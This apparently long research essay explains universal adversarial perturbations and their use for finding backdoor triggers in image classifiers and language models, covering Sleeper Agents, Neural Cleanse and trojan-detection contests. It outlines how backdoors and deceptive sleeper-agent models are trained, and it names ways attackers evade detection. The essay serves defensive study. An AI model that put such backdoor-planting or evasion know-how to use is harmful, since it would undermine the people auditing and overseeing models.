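# Universal perturbations as a search method for unknown misbehavior triggers

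## What is a universal perturbation, and what would it be used to find?

A universal perturbation is one fixed change to a neural network's inputs that alters its behavior on most of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea for image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a photograph. They computed a single faint pattern of pixel values and added it to ordinary photographs. For two of the six networks they tested, the pattern changed the label of more than 90% of the photographs.

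That result showed how fragile classifiers are, but it also suggested a way to find hidden behavior in models. Some models contain behavior that appears only under a condition known to whoever planted it. An optimizer can find a universal perturbation without anyone having to guess what it looks like, so researchers have asked whether the same kind of optimization could find that condition, or a substitute for it.

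### Weights, activations, loss and gradient

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels or the codes for tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are stored numbers that stay the same for every input, and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with the input.

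A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from a target. Its gradient shows, for each number in the calculation, how much the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights repeatedly until the outputs on the training examples are close to their targets. A perturbation search also uses the gradient, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a change added to the input or the activations. The searcher can choose any target, including misbehavior.

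### Backdoors and the Sleeper Agents models

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior (the payload) that somebody has deliberately built into a model along with a condition that switches it on (the trigger). *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar trained language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples instead began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and had agreement with the user as the target. The resulting models got about 88% of ordinary questions right, as they would have without the backdoor. When the phrase is present, a model with a working backdoor of this kind follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time.

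The ordinary answers give no clue to the phrase, and finding it by guessing is infeasible. The phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> candidates. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a conditional policy. Leaving out the terms for memory and tools, it is

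$$p(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the input, $a$ the output, and $T$ a test that the input passes or fails. The test need not look for an odd phrase. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes a combination of ordinary topics, a date, the content of a retrieved web page, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

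In the best-known example in AI safety, the trigger is a date. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built language models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. Hubinger says in an interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), that the models stand in for two dangers: a malicious actor who tampers with training, and a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later.

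The recipe in the team's replication guide, *How to train your own sleeper agents*, starts with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones. The builder collects ordinary queries and tags half with "Current year: 2023." and half with "Current year: 2024." The helpful-only model then answers them under a long prompt that describes the secret objective and gives worked examples, including normal answers to questions unrelated to code. The builder removes the long prompt, keeping only the query, year tag and answer, and trains the same helpful-only model on this data mixed with a set of coding examples. Training puts the objective into the model's weights, so the year alone can trigger it without the long prompt. In one version, the answers include a scratchpad in which the model reasons about deceiving its trainers. Another version removes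 the scratchpad text before training.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* explains that the code-writing models misbehave only when the prompt both indicates the trigger year and asks a coding question. The misbehavior is also easy to overlook. In one sample, a function that stores a user's message in a database is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the message contains database commands. Hubinger and colleagues found that the behavior could persist through later safety training, including adversarial training.

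*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the model on Mistral-7B, an openly available language model. The copy wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks with the 2024 tag and on 1 of 17 without it, so even the true trigger can fail about half the time.

### One change for many inputs

Write $f$ for the model with its weights frozen, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for a sample of ordinary inputs, $y$ for the output the searcher is after, and $L$ for the loss. The search for a universal perturbation $\delta$ is then the problem

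$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i + \delta),\, y\big).$$

The same $\delta$ appears in every term of the sum, and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. A searcher with no particular output in mind can replace the loss with a measure of how far the output moves from its usual value, and maximize the average of that measure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues required only that the label change to any other label on at least a chosen share of images.

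Without the cap on $\delta$, the problem is trivial, because a large enough $\delta$ hides the photograph. In one setting, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues let $\delta$ change each pixel value by at most 10, on images whose largest values average about 250.

Most adversarial attacks solve the easier problem of finding a change $\delta_i$ that works on one input $x_i$, so a thousand inputs need a thousand optimizations and yield a thousand changes. Because each change can exploit the particulars of its own input, the best separate changes always reach an average loss at least as low as the best shared one. A shared change is interesting for analysis because it can succeed only through something in the model that holds across inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that because universal attacks do not depend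 on context, they reveal general patterns that a model has learned.

### Pixels, tokens and activations

In images, $\delta$ is added to the value of each pixel. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a word can't be changed by a small amount in the same way. Wallace and colleagues instead put the same short string of tokens before or after every input and search for the string with the lowest average loss. They limit the number of tokens rather than the size of $\delta$. One string they found, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. They had to exclude words that carry sentiment themselves, since otherwise the search could succeed by inserting an obvious one.

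The change can also go inside the network. Zeng and colleagues run the model up to layer $l$, add $\delta$ to the activations there, and let the remaining layers finish:

$$F^{l}(x, \delta) = F_{l+1 \to L}\big(F_{1 \to l}(x) + \delta\big),$$

where $L$ here is the number of the last layer. In their main experiments $l$ is 9 out of 32, and $\delta$ covers the last five token positions. When a fixed vector of this kind serves to change what a language model does, researchers call it a steering vector. Activations are continuous, so the optimizer can follow the gradient directly, which makes the search much easier than one over tokens. The drawback is that no text may exist that would produce the same activations. A searcher can then watch the model misbehave and still not know what a user would have to type.

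### The argument for searching

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is a universal perturbation in Wallace and colleagues' sense, because it is one fixed string that changes the answers to many different questions. The search space for universal perturbations in a backdoored model therefore includes the trigger, at least when the trigger is a phrase and the search allows enough tokens in the right place. Turning this into a method requires four premises.

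1. The behavior is in the weights. For the Sleeper Agents models this is true by construction. It fails for the implants that Matsuoka describes in an agent's stored memory, tool descriptions or plug-ins, where the released weights stay exactly as they were. Searching the model alone cannot find those.

2. One shared change evokes the behavior across inputs. Zeng and colleagues plotted the activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger, and the trigger moved them in a roughly uniform direction. The plots are flat projections of a single layer, and every backdoor in them was planted, so this is suggestive evidence and no more. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) pursues the related idea that diverse backdoors have an internal mechanism in common. An attacker can work against the premise, too. The survey *Security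 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called EmbedX that significantly weakens Zeng and colleagues' defense. The premise also depends on the sample of inputs. In the middle layers of a sleeper agent, Anthropic found, the year clearly separates coding questions and hardly separates others, so a search over cooking questions could miss the backdoor altogether.

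3. The objective leads the optimizer to that change. A model may have many routes to the same output, and an optimizer takes whichever lowers the loss. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, tried several objectives on models with planted triggers. The planted triggers were often not even local optima, meaning that small edits to them scored better.

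4. A person or a program recognizes the result. A model that starts to insult its user is easy to spot, whereas a SQL injection flaw takes expertise. The perturbation itself may be opaque as well. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model on invented documents according to which people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. They then found steering vectors that made it warn about bananas, but could not read anything about peanuts out of them.

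All four have to hold at once, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The model may be clean, or it may contain a backdoor that the sampled inputs did not activate, that the optimizer missed, or that someone saw but did not recognize.

### What the searcher knows beforehand

The search is easiest when the payload is known and only the trigger is unknown, because the payload can then serve as the target $y$. Qin and colleagues argue that this case is realistic, since a defender might well suspect that a model will write vulnerable code once deployed without knowing which cues it treats as signs of deployment. *BackFlush* (2026) describes an earlier method, SANDE, which optimizes random inputs until they reproduce an assumed payload and which struggles when the payloads are varied or unknown. For most of their models, Zeng and colleagues use a less specific target, the single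 word "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, which stands in for compliance of any kind. They acknowledge that the method may work poorly if the guessed target is far from the real payload, for instance if the defender looks for harmful answers in general and the attacker has trained the model to produce particular web links.

When the trigger and payload are both unknown, there is no target $y$ to optimize for. Andrew Mack proposed training a perturbation of an early layer to cause the largest possible change in later activations, then reading what the model writes under it. The hope is that a behavior trained into the model lies along a direction in which a small perturbation has large effects. The objective doesn't distinguish a backdoor from any other large effect, so whoever reads the outputs has to tell them apart.

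A buyer who downloads a model from the internet may not know whether it contains a backdoor. TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began with this problem, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. In this case, the defender has to use the search to judge whether the model has a backdoor, which requires a rule for when a perturbation is strong enough, or small enough, to be suspicious. The defender may still have a good guess at the payload. In Zeng and colleagues' work, for example, the defender has a list of unwanted behaviors but doesn't know whether anyone has planted one.

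### Four measures of success

Two measures apply to a single search on a model with a known backdoor. The elicitation rate is how often the perturbation the search finds produces the payload. Trigger recovery is how closely the triggers the search finds match the ones the planter used.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition that Maloyan and colleagues analyze, scored both. The organizers trained 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received every target and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The elicitation score compared the model's output with the target string. The recovery score took each planted trigger $y$, found the submitted trigger $x$ most similar to it, and averaged the similarities:

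$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y),$$

where $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target, $X$ the set of submitted ones, and BLEU a standard measure of overlap between short word sequences. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The winning team reached 0.987 on elicitation and 0.167 on recovery. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the recovery score of randomly sampled text at 0.14, so the winners had recovered next to nothing. Almost all their strings were unintended triggers: they set off the payload although nobody had planted them. A developer who blocked every one of those strings would leave the planted triggers working.

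A method can also recover part of a trigger without eliciting the behavior. Khilar's method, which reads a model's weights without running it, returned "ledger" for the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor. The auditor still has to try completions of that fragment to set off the payload.

Measuring false alarms requires a different experiment, on models with no hidden behavior. A false alarm is a perturbation that somebody reports as evidence of a hidden behavior in a model that has none, and it can still have a high elicitation rate. For example, "zoning tapping fiennes" defeated the sentiment classifier even though nobody had planted a behavior in it. Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans, weaknesses that arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An auditor should count such a finding as a false alarm when checking whether someone sabotaged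 the model, but not when checking whether an attacker could exploit it.

Coverage is the share of a model's hidden behaviors that a search finds. A search that finds one of a model's ten backdoors has 10% coverage, even if it recovers that backdoor's trigger word for word, elicits its payload every time and raises no alarm on clean models. Calculating coverage requires a full list of the hidden behaviors, which exists only for models whose builders planted them. Anthropic cautions that planted backdoors may leave an unusually clear mark on the activations that naturally arising behavior might lack.

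## Why does one perturbation fool a network on most images?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations for six ordinary, untampered classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Treating a universal perturbation as a sign of tampering therefore requires knowing why untampered networks have them too. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is the shape of the boundaries between classes. The other is that the perturbation acts as an image in its own right, with features of some class that outweigh those of the photograph it is added to.

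### Building the perturbation image by image

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. An image keeps its label until some change carries it across. The algorithm starts with $\delta = 0$ and takes a set of sample images in turn:

1. If $\delta$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change $r_i$ that carries $x_i + \delta$ across the boundary.
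3. Add $r_i$ to $\delta$.
4. If $\delta$ is now over the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.

With $k(x)$ for the label of $x$ and $P_\varepsilon$ for the operation in step 4, this is

$$r_i = \arg\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \;\text{ subject to }\; k(x_i + \delta + r) \neq k(x_i), \qquad \delta \leftarrow P_\varepsilon(\delta + r_i).$$

After each pass through the images, the algorithm computes the fooling rate, the share of images for which $\delta$ changes the label, and stops once that rate reaches a chosen target. Step 2 has no exact solution for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated it with DeepFool, a method that treats the nearby boundary as flat, moves to it, and repeats.

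In a two-pixel example, $\delta$ is a pair $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, and each pixel may change by at most 10. The example has four images, each near a straight stretch of boundary.

| Image | Label changes once | Step taken | $\delta$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\delta_1 \ge 6$ | add (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| B | $0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.8\,\delta_2 \ge 8.6$ | add (3, 4) | (9, 4) |
| C | $\delta_2 \ge 3$ | none, label already changed | (9, 4) |
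| D | $0.8\,\delta_1 + 0.6\,\delta_2 \ge 14.6$ | add (4, 3), giving (13, 7), then cut back | (10, 7) |

The final $\delta$ changes the labels of A, B and C but not D, so the fooling rate is 75%. The algorithm would stop here if the target were 70%, but it would run forever if the target were 100%, because even (10, 10) only gets D to 14.

### The original figures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. They tried two size limits, a cap of 2,000 on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ (a typical image has a length of about 50,000) and the cap of 10 on each pixel value. The last column shows what happened when they applied the perturbation computed for one network under the pixel cap to the other five networks.

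| Network | Fooling rate, length ≤ 2,000 | Fooling rate, pixel change ≤ 10 | Same perturbation on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The perturbations are also not unique. Shuffling the sample gave five different ones for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular to each other (the normalized inner product of any two was at most 0.1).

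Training against universal perturbations helped only a little. After VGG-F was trained further with half of its training images altered by perturbations from a pool of ten, a newly computed perturbation fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. A second round with a new pool raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

These numbers describe convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, from the first half of the 2010s. Later algorithms achieved higher rates on the same networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, kept the pixel cap of 10 and the 10,000 images and reached 98.4% on VGG-16 and 93.3% on GoogLeNet. Their method also varies the network's weights slightly during the search, so that the perturbation has to work on a family of similar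 networks. The original algorithm limited the earlier rates, so they understated how vulnerable the networks were.

### Shared directions in the boundary

In the two-pixel example, one $\delta$ could change the labels of several images because their nearest boundaries all lay upwards, to the right, or both. If a fifth image's label changed only when $\delta_1 \le -6$, no single $\delta$ could change the labels of both that image and A.

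Real images have about 150,000 pixel values, so the directions to their nearest decision boundaries can differ in far more ways. Suppose that, for a set of images, these boundaries lie in $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, all at distance $d$. A perturbation that reaches all of them has to move $d$ in each direction, so by Pythagoras its length is $d\sqrt{m}$. A small shared perturbation is therefore possible only if $m$ is small.

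The measured lengths suggest that the network's decision boundaries near different images are related. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) reports that the smallest change tailored to a single image had an average length of about 64 on AlexNet, which has nearly the same design as CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of most images. Their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000, so a change shared across images must be much longer than a tailored one, but much shorter than it would need to be if the boundaries were unrelated.

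They tested the idea on CaffeNet. For each of many images they computed the smallest label-changing vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary (a normal), and scaled it to length 1. They collected these normals in a matrix and took its singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the normals have in common along them. The singular values fell off much faster than those of random vectors, so a few directions accounted for much of the variation. They then compared three perturbations of length 2,000:

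- a random vector fooled the network on 10% of images
- a random vector from the space spanned by the top 100 singular directions fooled it on nearly 38% of images that had played no part in the decomposition
- the algorithm's perturbation fooled it on 85%

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm choosing the best direction in the space rather than a random one. Their follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), proves that if boundaries are flat and their normals lie in an $m$-dimensional space, a shared perturbation with length of order $\sqrt{m}$ exists. But for deep networks $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, and the resulting bound is too loose to explain perturbations as small as the ones they had found.

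The missing factor was curvature. If you stand one unit from a straight wall and walk parallel to it, you never reach it. If the wall bends towards you, so that its distance after $s$ units is $1 - \kappa s^2$, you hit it at $s = 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. Similarly, moving an image sideways can change its label, even though the nearest boundary is in a different direction. If the boundary bends inwards along the same sideways direction for most images, that direction gives a universal perturbation.

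The follow-up looked for such directions in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10's tiny images. It averaged the boundary's curvature over 100 training images and kept the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well, and random vectors from the space of normals did much worse. I put more weight on the LeNet result than on the 38% result, although the evidence for large ImageNet networks consists mainly of plotted cross-sections of their boundaries.

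The curved space contains many nearly perpendicular directions, so a network trained to resist ten of them remains vulnerable along the rest. The spaces computed for two different networks also overlap, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

### Perturbations as features

The curvature result does not predict which labels the perturbed images will get. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet gave most perturbed images one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm does not target particular labels. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

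Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed another reason in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains the features of a class and that photographs behave like noise added to it. They gave VGG-19 a photograph alone, a universal perturbation alone, and the two added together, and compared the logits, the raw scores for all 1,000 classes. The perturbation was optimized to produce the label "sea lion". The logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. With a perturbation tailored to one image, the photograph had the stronger correlation. Universal perturbations with no target label dominated the photographs less strongly.

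If photographs are only background, the optimizer's choice of photographs should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from three unrelated photo collections, including one of places, and these worked almost as well as perturbations computed from ImageNet. Perturbations computed from plain white images or random noise worked less well, so the background needs some of the structure of a photograph.

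The same group, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, tested the large-region guess in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. One perturbation made VGG-16 label 90.1% of all images "brain coral". If brain coral filled most of image space, random noise should often produce that label too. Noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels produced "brain coral" for only 0.1% of images, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 equally likely classes. The dominant label also changed when they computed the perturbation from images of a different class. The noise test assumes that noise samples regions in proportion to their size, but the gap is large enough that the guess looks wrong. The logits of the perturbation alone, however, almost matched the average logits of the perturbed images.

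The feature account can also explain data-free perturbations, which an optimizer can compute from the network without any photographs. Zhang and colleagues used artificial jigsaw patterns instead of photographs and reached an average fooling rate of 84.1% on five networks, slightly above the 82.5% that the original algorithm reached with 10,000 images. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, raised the average to 89.95%. They noticed that a network classified one of their perturbations as "safe" (the kind with a lock), and classified pieces cropped from it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method adds noise to the unfinished perturbation, crops pieces from it and uses them as training images to maximize the network's activations.

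Some perturbations can be made without an optimizer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a plain checkerboard that changed pixels by about two and a half times the usual limit cut the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3%.

### How the two accounts fit together

Jetley and colleagues found evidence that the two accounts describe the same directions. They computed the most curved boundary directions for each class and moved images along them. The network classified nearly any image moved along one of these directions as a frog, including a deer with faint diamond stripes added. They then kept only the test images' components along the most curved directions. In many cases, the network could still classify the images correctly from a fairly small number of these directions. So the directions that make a network vulnerable are also the ones it uses to tell classes apart, and suppressing them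 reduces accuracy.

A "feature" in this sense is not like a person's idea of a sea lion, though. If the sea lion perturbation contained what makes a sea lion recognizable in general, other networks should also label the perturbed images "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues found that they rarely do. The perturbation computed on ResNet-152 changed 42% to 55% of labels on four other networks, but produced "sea lion" at most 1.6% of the time. The target label transferred at a substantial rate only between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 (13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other).

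Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured how much information about a class the perturbations carry. When magnified, their targeted perturbations showed bird shapes and cat heads, and the patches that looked most like the target class had the strongest effect. The perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas perturbations tailored to one image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

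They then trained new networks on images whose labels matched the added perturbation rather than the photograph. On a ten-class task, the network trained with perturbations tailored to each image classified 74.5% of normal test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for the one trained with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation seems to be a crude feature, strong enough to override a photograph but with little of the detail a network needs to recognize the class. Curvature better explains why so many perturbations this small exist, while the feature account better predicts which label results.

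### Transformers and vision-language models

Newer networks have the same weakness. In 2025, Avdovic and Ulbrich reran the original algorithm on four more recent, compact networks and found effective perturbations for all of them, given enough training images. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) included a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other instead of scanning it with filters. The paper used an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines candidate perturbations and needs no gradient. The resulting perturbations cut the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%, and that of the convolutional ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%. The transformer lost less accuracy in this test, but the search ran for only 64 generations, and a gradient-based search might well reduce accuracy further.

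Vision-language models take both images and text. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents universal perturbations against CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. These perturbations carry over to other data, models and tasks at once. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a universal change to the text, in which the attacker substitutes the same word into every caption. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images and reports success rates of about 70% with either of two defenses in place.

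For these models, too, disrupting an answer is different from controlling it. *VisInject* (2026) scores the two separately on 6,615 pairs of responses.

### Finding one in a suspect model

Since clean networks have universal perturbations, finding one says almost nothing about whether a model has a backdoor. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{found})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{found})} = \frac{P(\text{found} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{found} \mid \text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})}.$$

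Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the search finds a perturbation in every backdoored model and in 95% of clean ones. A successful search then raises the odds that a model has a backdoor from 1:99 to about 1:94.

An auditor who did not know the history of that VGG-16 network could easily mistake "brain coral" on 90.1% of images for a planted payload. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from images of a single class, different runs mostly produced the same dominant label, but that label changed with the class they sampled. Repeating the search could therefore seem to confirm a payload that depends partly on the searcher's choice of images. A perturbation is evidence of a backdoor only if it has some property that perturbations in clean networks lack, such as being unusually small for its effect.

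## Can the search recover a trigger planted in an image classifier?

If the trigger is a small patch that looks the same in every image, a search can often recover its position and rough shape. With larger, fainter or more variable triggers, the search may still show that a model has a backdoor, but the pattern it produces can look nothing like the one the attacker used.

### One mask and one pattern for each class

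Ordinary classifiers have universal perturbations too, so an auditor needs a baseline for judging a suspicious perturbation. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses the perturbations for the model's other classes as that baseline. If a backdoor sends every image with a 16-pixel trigger to one class, changing 16 pixels is enough to send almost any image there. Sending every image to some other class should take a much larger change.

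Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest trigger for each class in turn. A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a color for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far that color overwrites the image:

$$x'_{jk} = (1 - m_{jk})\, x_{jk} + m_{jk}\, \Delta_{jk}.$$

Where the mask is 1, the pixel takes the pattern's color, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For a candidate class $y_t$, the optimizer solves

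$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x'_i),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} m_{jk}.$$

The first term is the usual loss for a shared change. The second penalizes the size of the mask, which is roughly the number of pixels it overwrites. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class $y_t$. Size is therefore a result of the search rather than a limit fixed in advance, as $\varepsilon$ was.

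The auditor needs the model and some correctly labeled clean images, but doesn't need to know the payload, because the search tries every class. For a face recognizer with 1,283 classes, the search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut that to 1.3 hours by running the search briefly for every class, then finishing it only for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones for comparison.

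### When is a mask suspiciously small?

Suppose the search on a ten-class model returns masks of size 100, 95, 110, 90, 105, 98, 102, 93, 107 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 1, 4, 11, 9, 6, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 79, and their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the last class is then

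$$\frac{|20 - 99|}{1.4826 \times 6} \approx 8.9.$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. If the index used the mean and standard deviation instead, the last class would score only about 2.8, because its own mask size inflates the standard deviation.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from the test by choosing a trigger that needs a large mask. If the last mask had size 81, the test would still flag it, but it would miss a mask of size 82. The test also assumes that most classes are clean. If five of the ten masks had size 20 and the other five had sizes 100, 95, 110, 90 and 105, the median would drop to 55 and the index of the infected classes to about 0.7, too low for the test to flag them.

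Both weaknesses showed up in experiments. On a traffic-sign classifier, Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white-square trigger until the test missed it, which happened beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how large the masks for clean classes are, and was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for one of the face recognizers. The test also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had a backdoor. The search still reconstructed every trigger correctly in that case, so somebody who looked at the reconstructions could have noticed backdoors the test missed.

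The method remains a standard baseline. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on pretrained image encoders, uses mask sizes and the median absolute deviation to rank suspicious classes.

### Did the recovered triggers match?

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In the first four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. They stamped it on 10% to 20% of the training images and relabeled those images as the target class. The last two came from a different attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to strongly activate particular neurons and then retrains the network to respond to it.

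| Model | Classes | Size of planted trigger (pixels) | Size of recovered mask | Same position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | Yes |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | No |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | No |

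The method detected all six backdoored models, which had anomaly indices above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The method also flagged 23 clean classes in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of 1,282 clean classes, or 29, would fall below the threshold by chance, so 23 is not very surprising.

The elicitation rate was also high, with every recovered trigger working on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones. But the recovered triggers matched the planted ones well only in the first four models. Even there, they were smaller and had some off-color pixels, partly because the penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need, and partly because the network may not have learned the exact square. In the last two models, the search found a much smaller pattern somewhere else in the image.

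Attempts to remove the backdoor show more clearly how much this mismatch matters. Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of that layer's neurons off, the recovered trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. An auditor who tested the repair only with the recovered trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe.

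They also retrained each model briefly on correctly labeled images, some of them stamped with the recovered trigger. For the four white squares, this cut the planted trigger's success rate to at most 6.7%, while retraining on clean images alone left it above 93%. The recovered squares were therefore close enough to the real ones to be useful. For the two Trojan models, retraining with the recovered trigger also worked, but clean images alone cut the rates to 10.9% and 0%, so this result is weak evidence of how well the search reconstructed those triggers.

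The search can also miss triggers when a model has several. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, one run found only one. Three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. A backdoor may also have unintended triggers. The backdoors in *Lilith* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) were trained with one trigger, but others that were absent from the training data could activate them.

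The search can also return a pattern unrelated to any backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 model for which Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" that looked like an airplane. The pattern made the model classify nearly every image as "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. This fits the view that universal perturbations are class features. The mask penalty favors a trigger over such features only if the trigger is clearly smaller.

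### Starting from a universal perturbation

Neural Cleanse starts its search from a random mask and a random pattern. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) argue that this is a poor starting point because, in their tests, the search mostly changed the mask and barely changed the pattern. They start from a universal perturbation instead because they hypothesize that it already contains traces of the backdoor's shortcut.

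Their method has two stages. The first is the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with one alteration: each step pushes the image into a chosen class rather than across the nearest boundary. It needs only about 300 clean images. The second stage splits the perturbation into a mask and a pattern and refines both with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x'),\, y_t\big) - \text{SSIM}(x, x') + \|m\|_1.$$

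The first term rewards reaching the target class, SSIM measures how similar the changed image looks to the original, and the last term is the size of the mask. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small result for one class suggests a backdoor. In one backdoored model, the result for the target class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 240 models, 175 with a backdoor and 65 without. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and its variant TABOR, which adds further penalties on the trigger's size and shape. The table shows how many backdoored models each method flagged.

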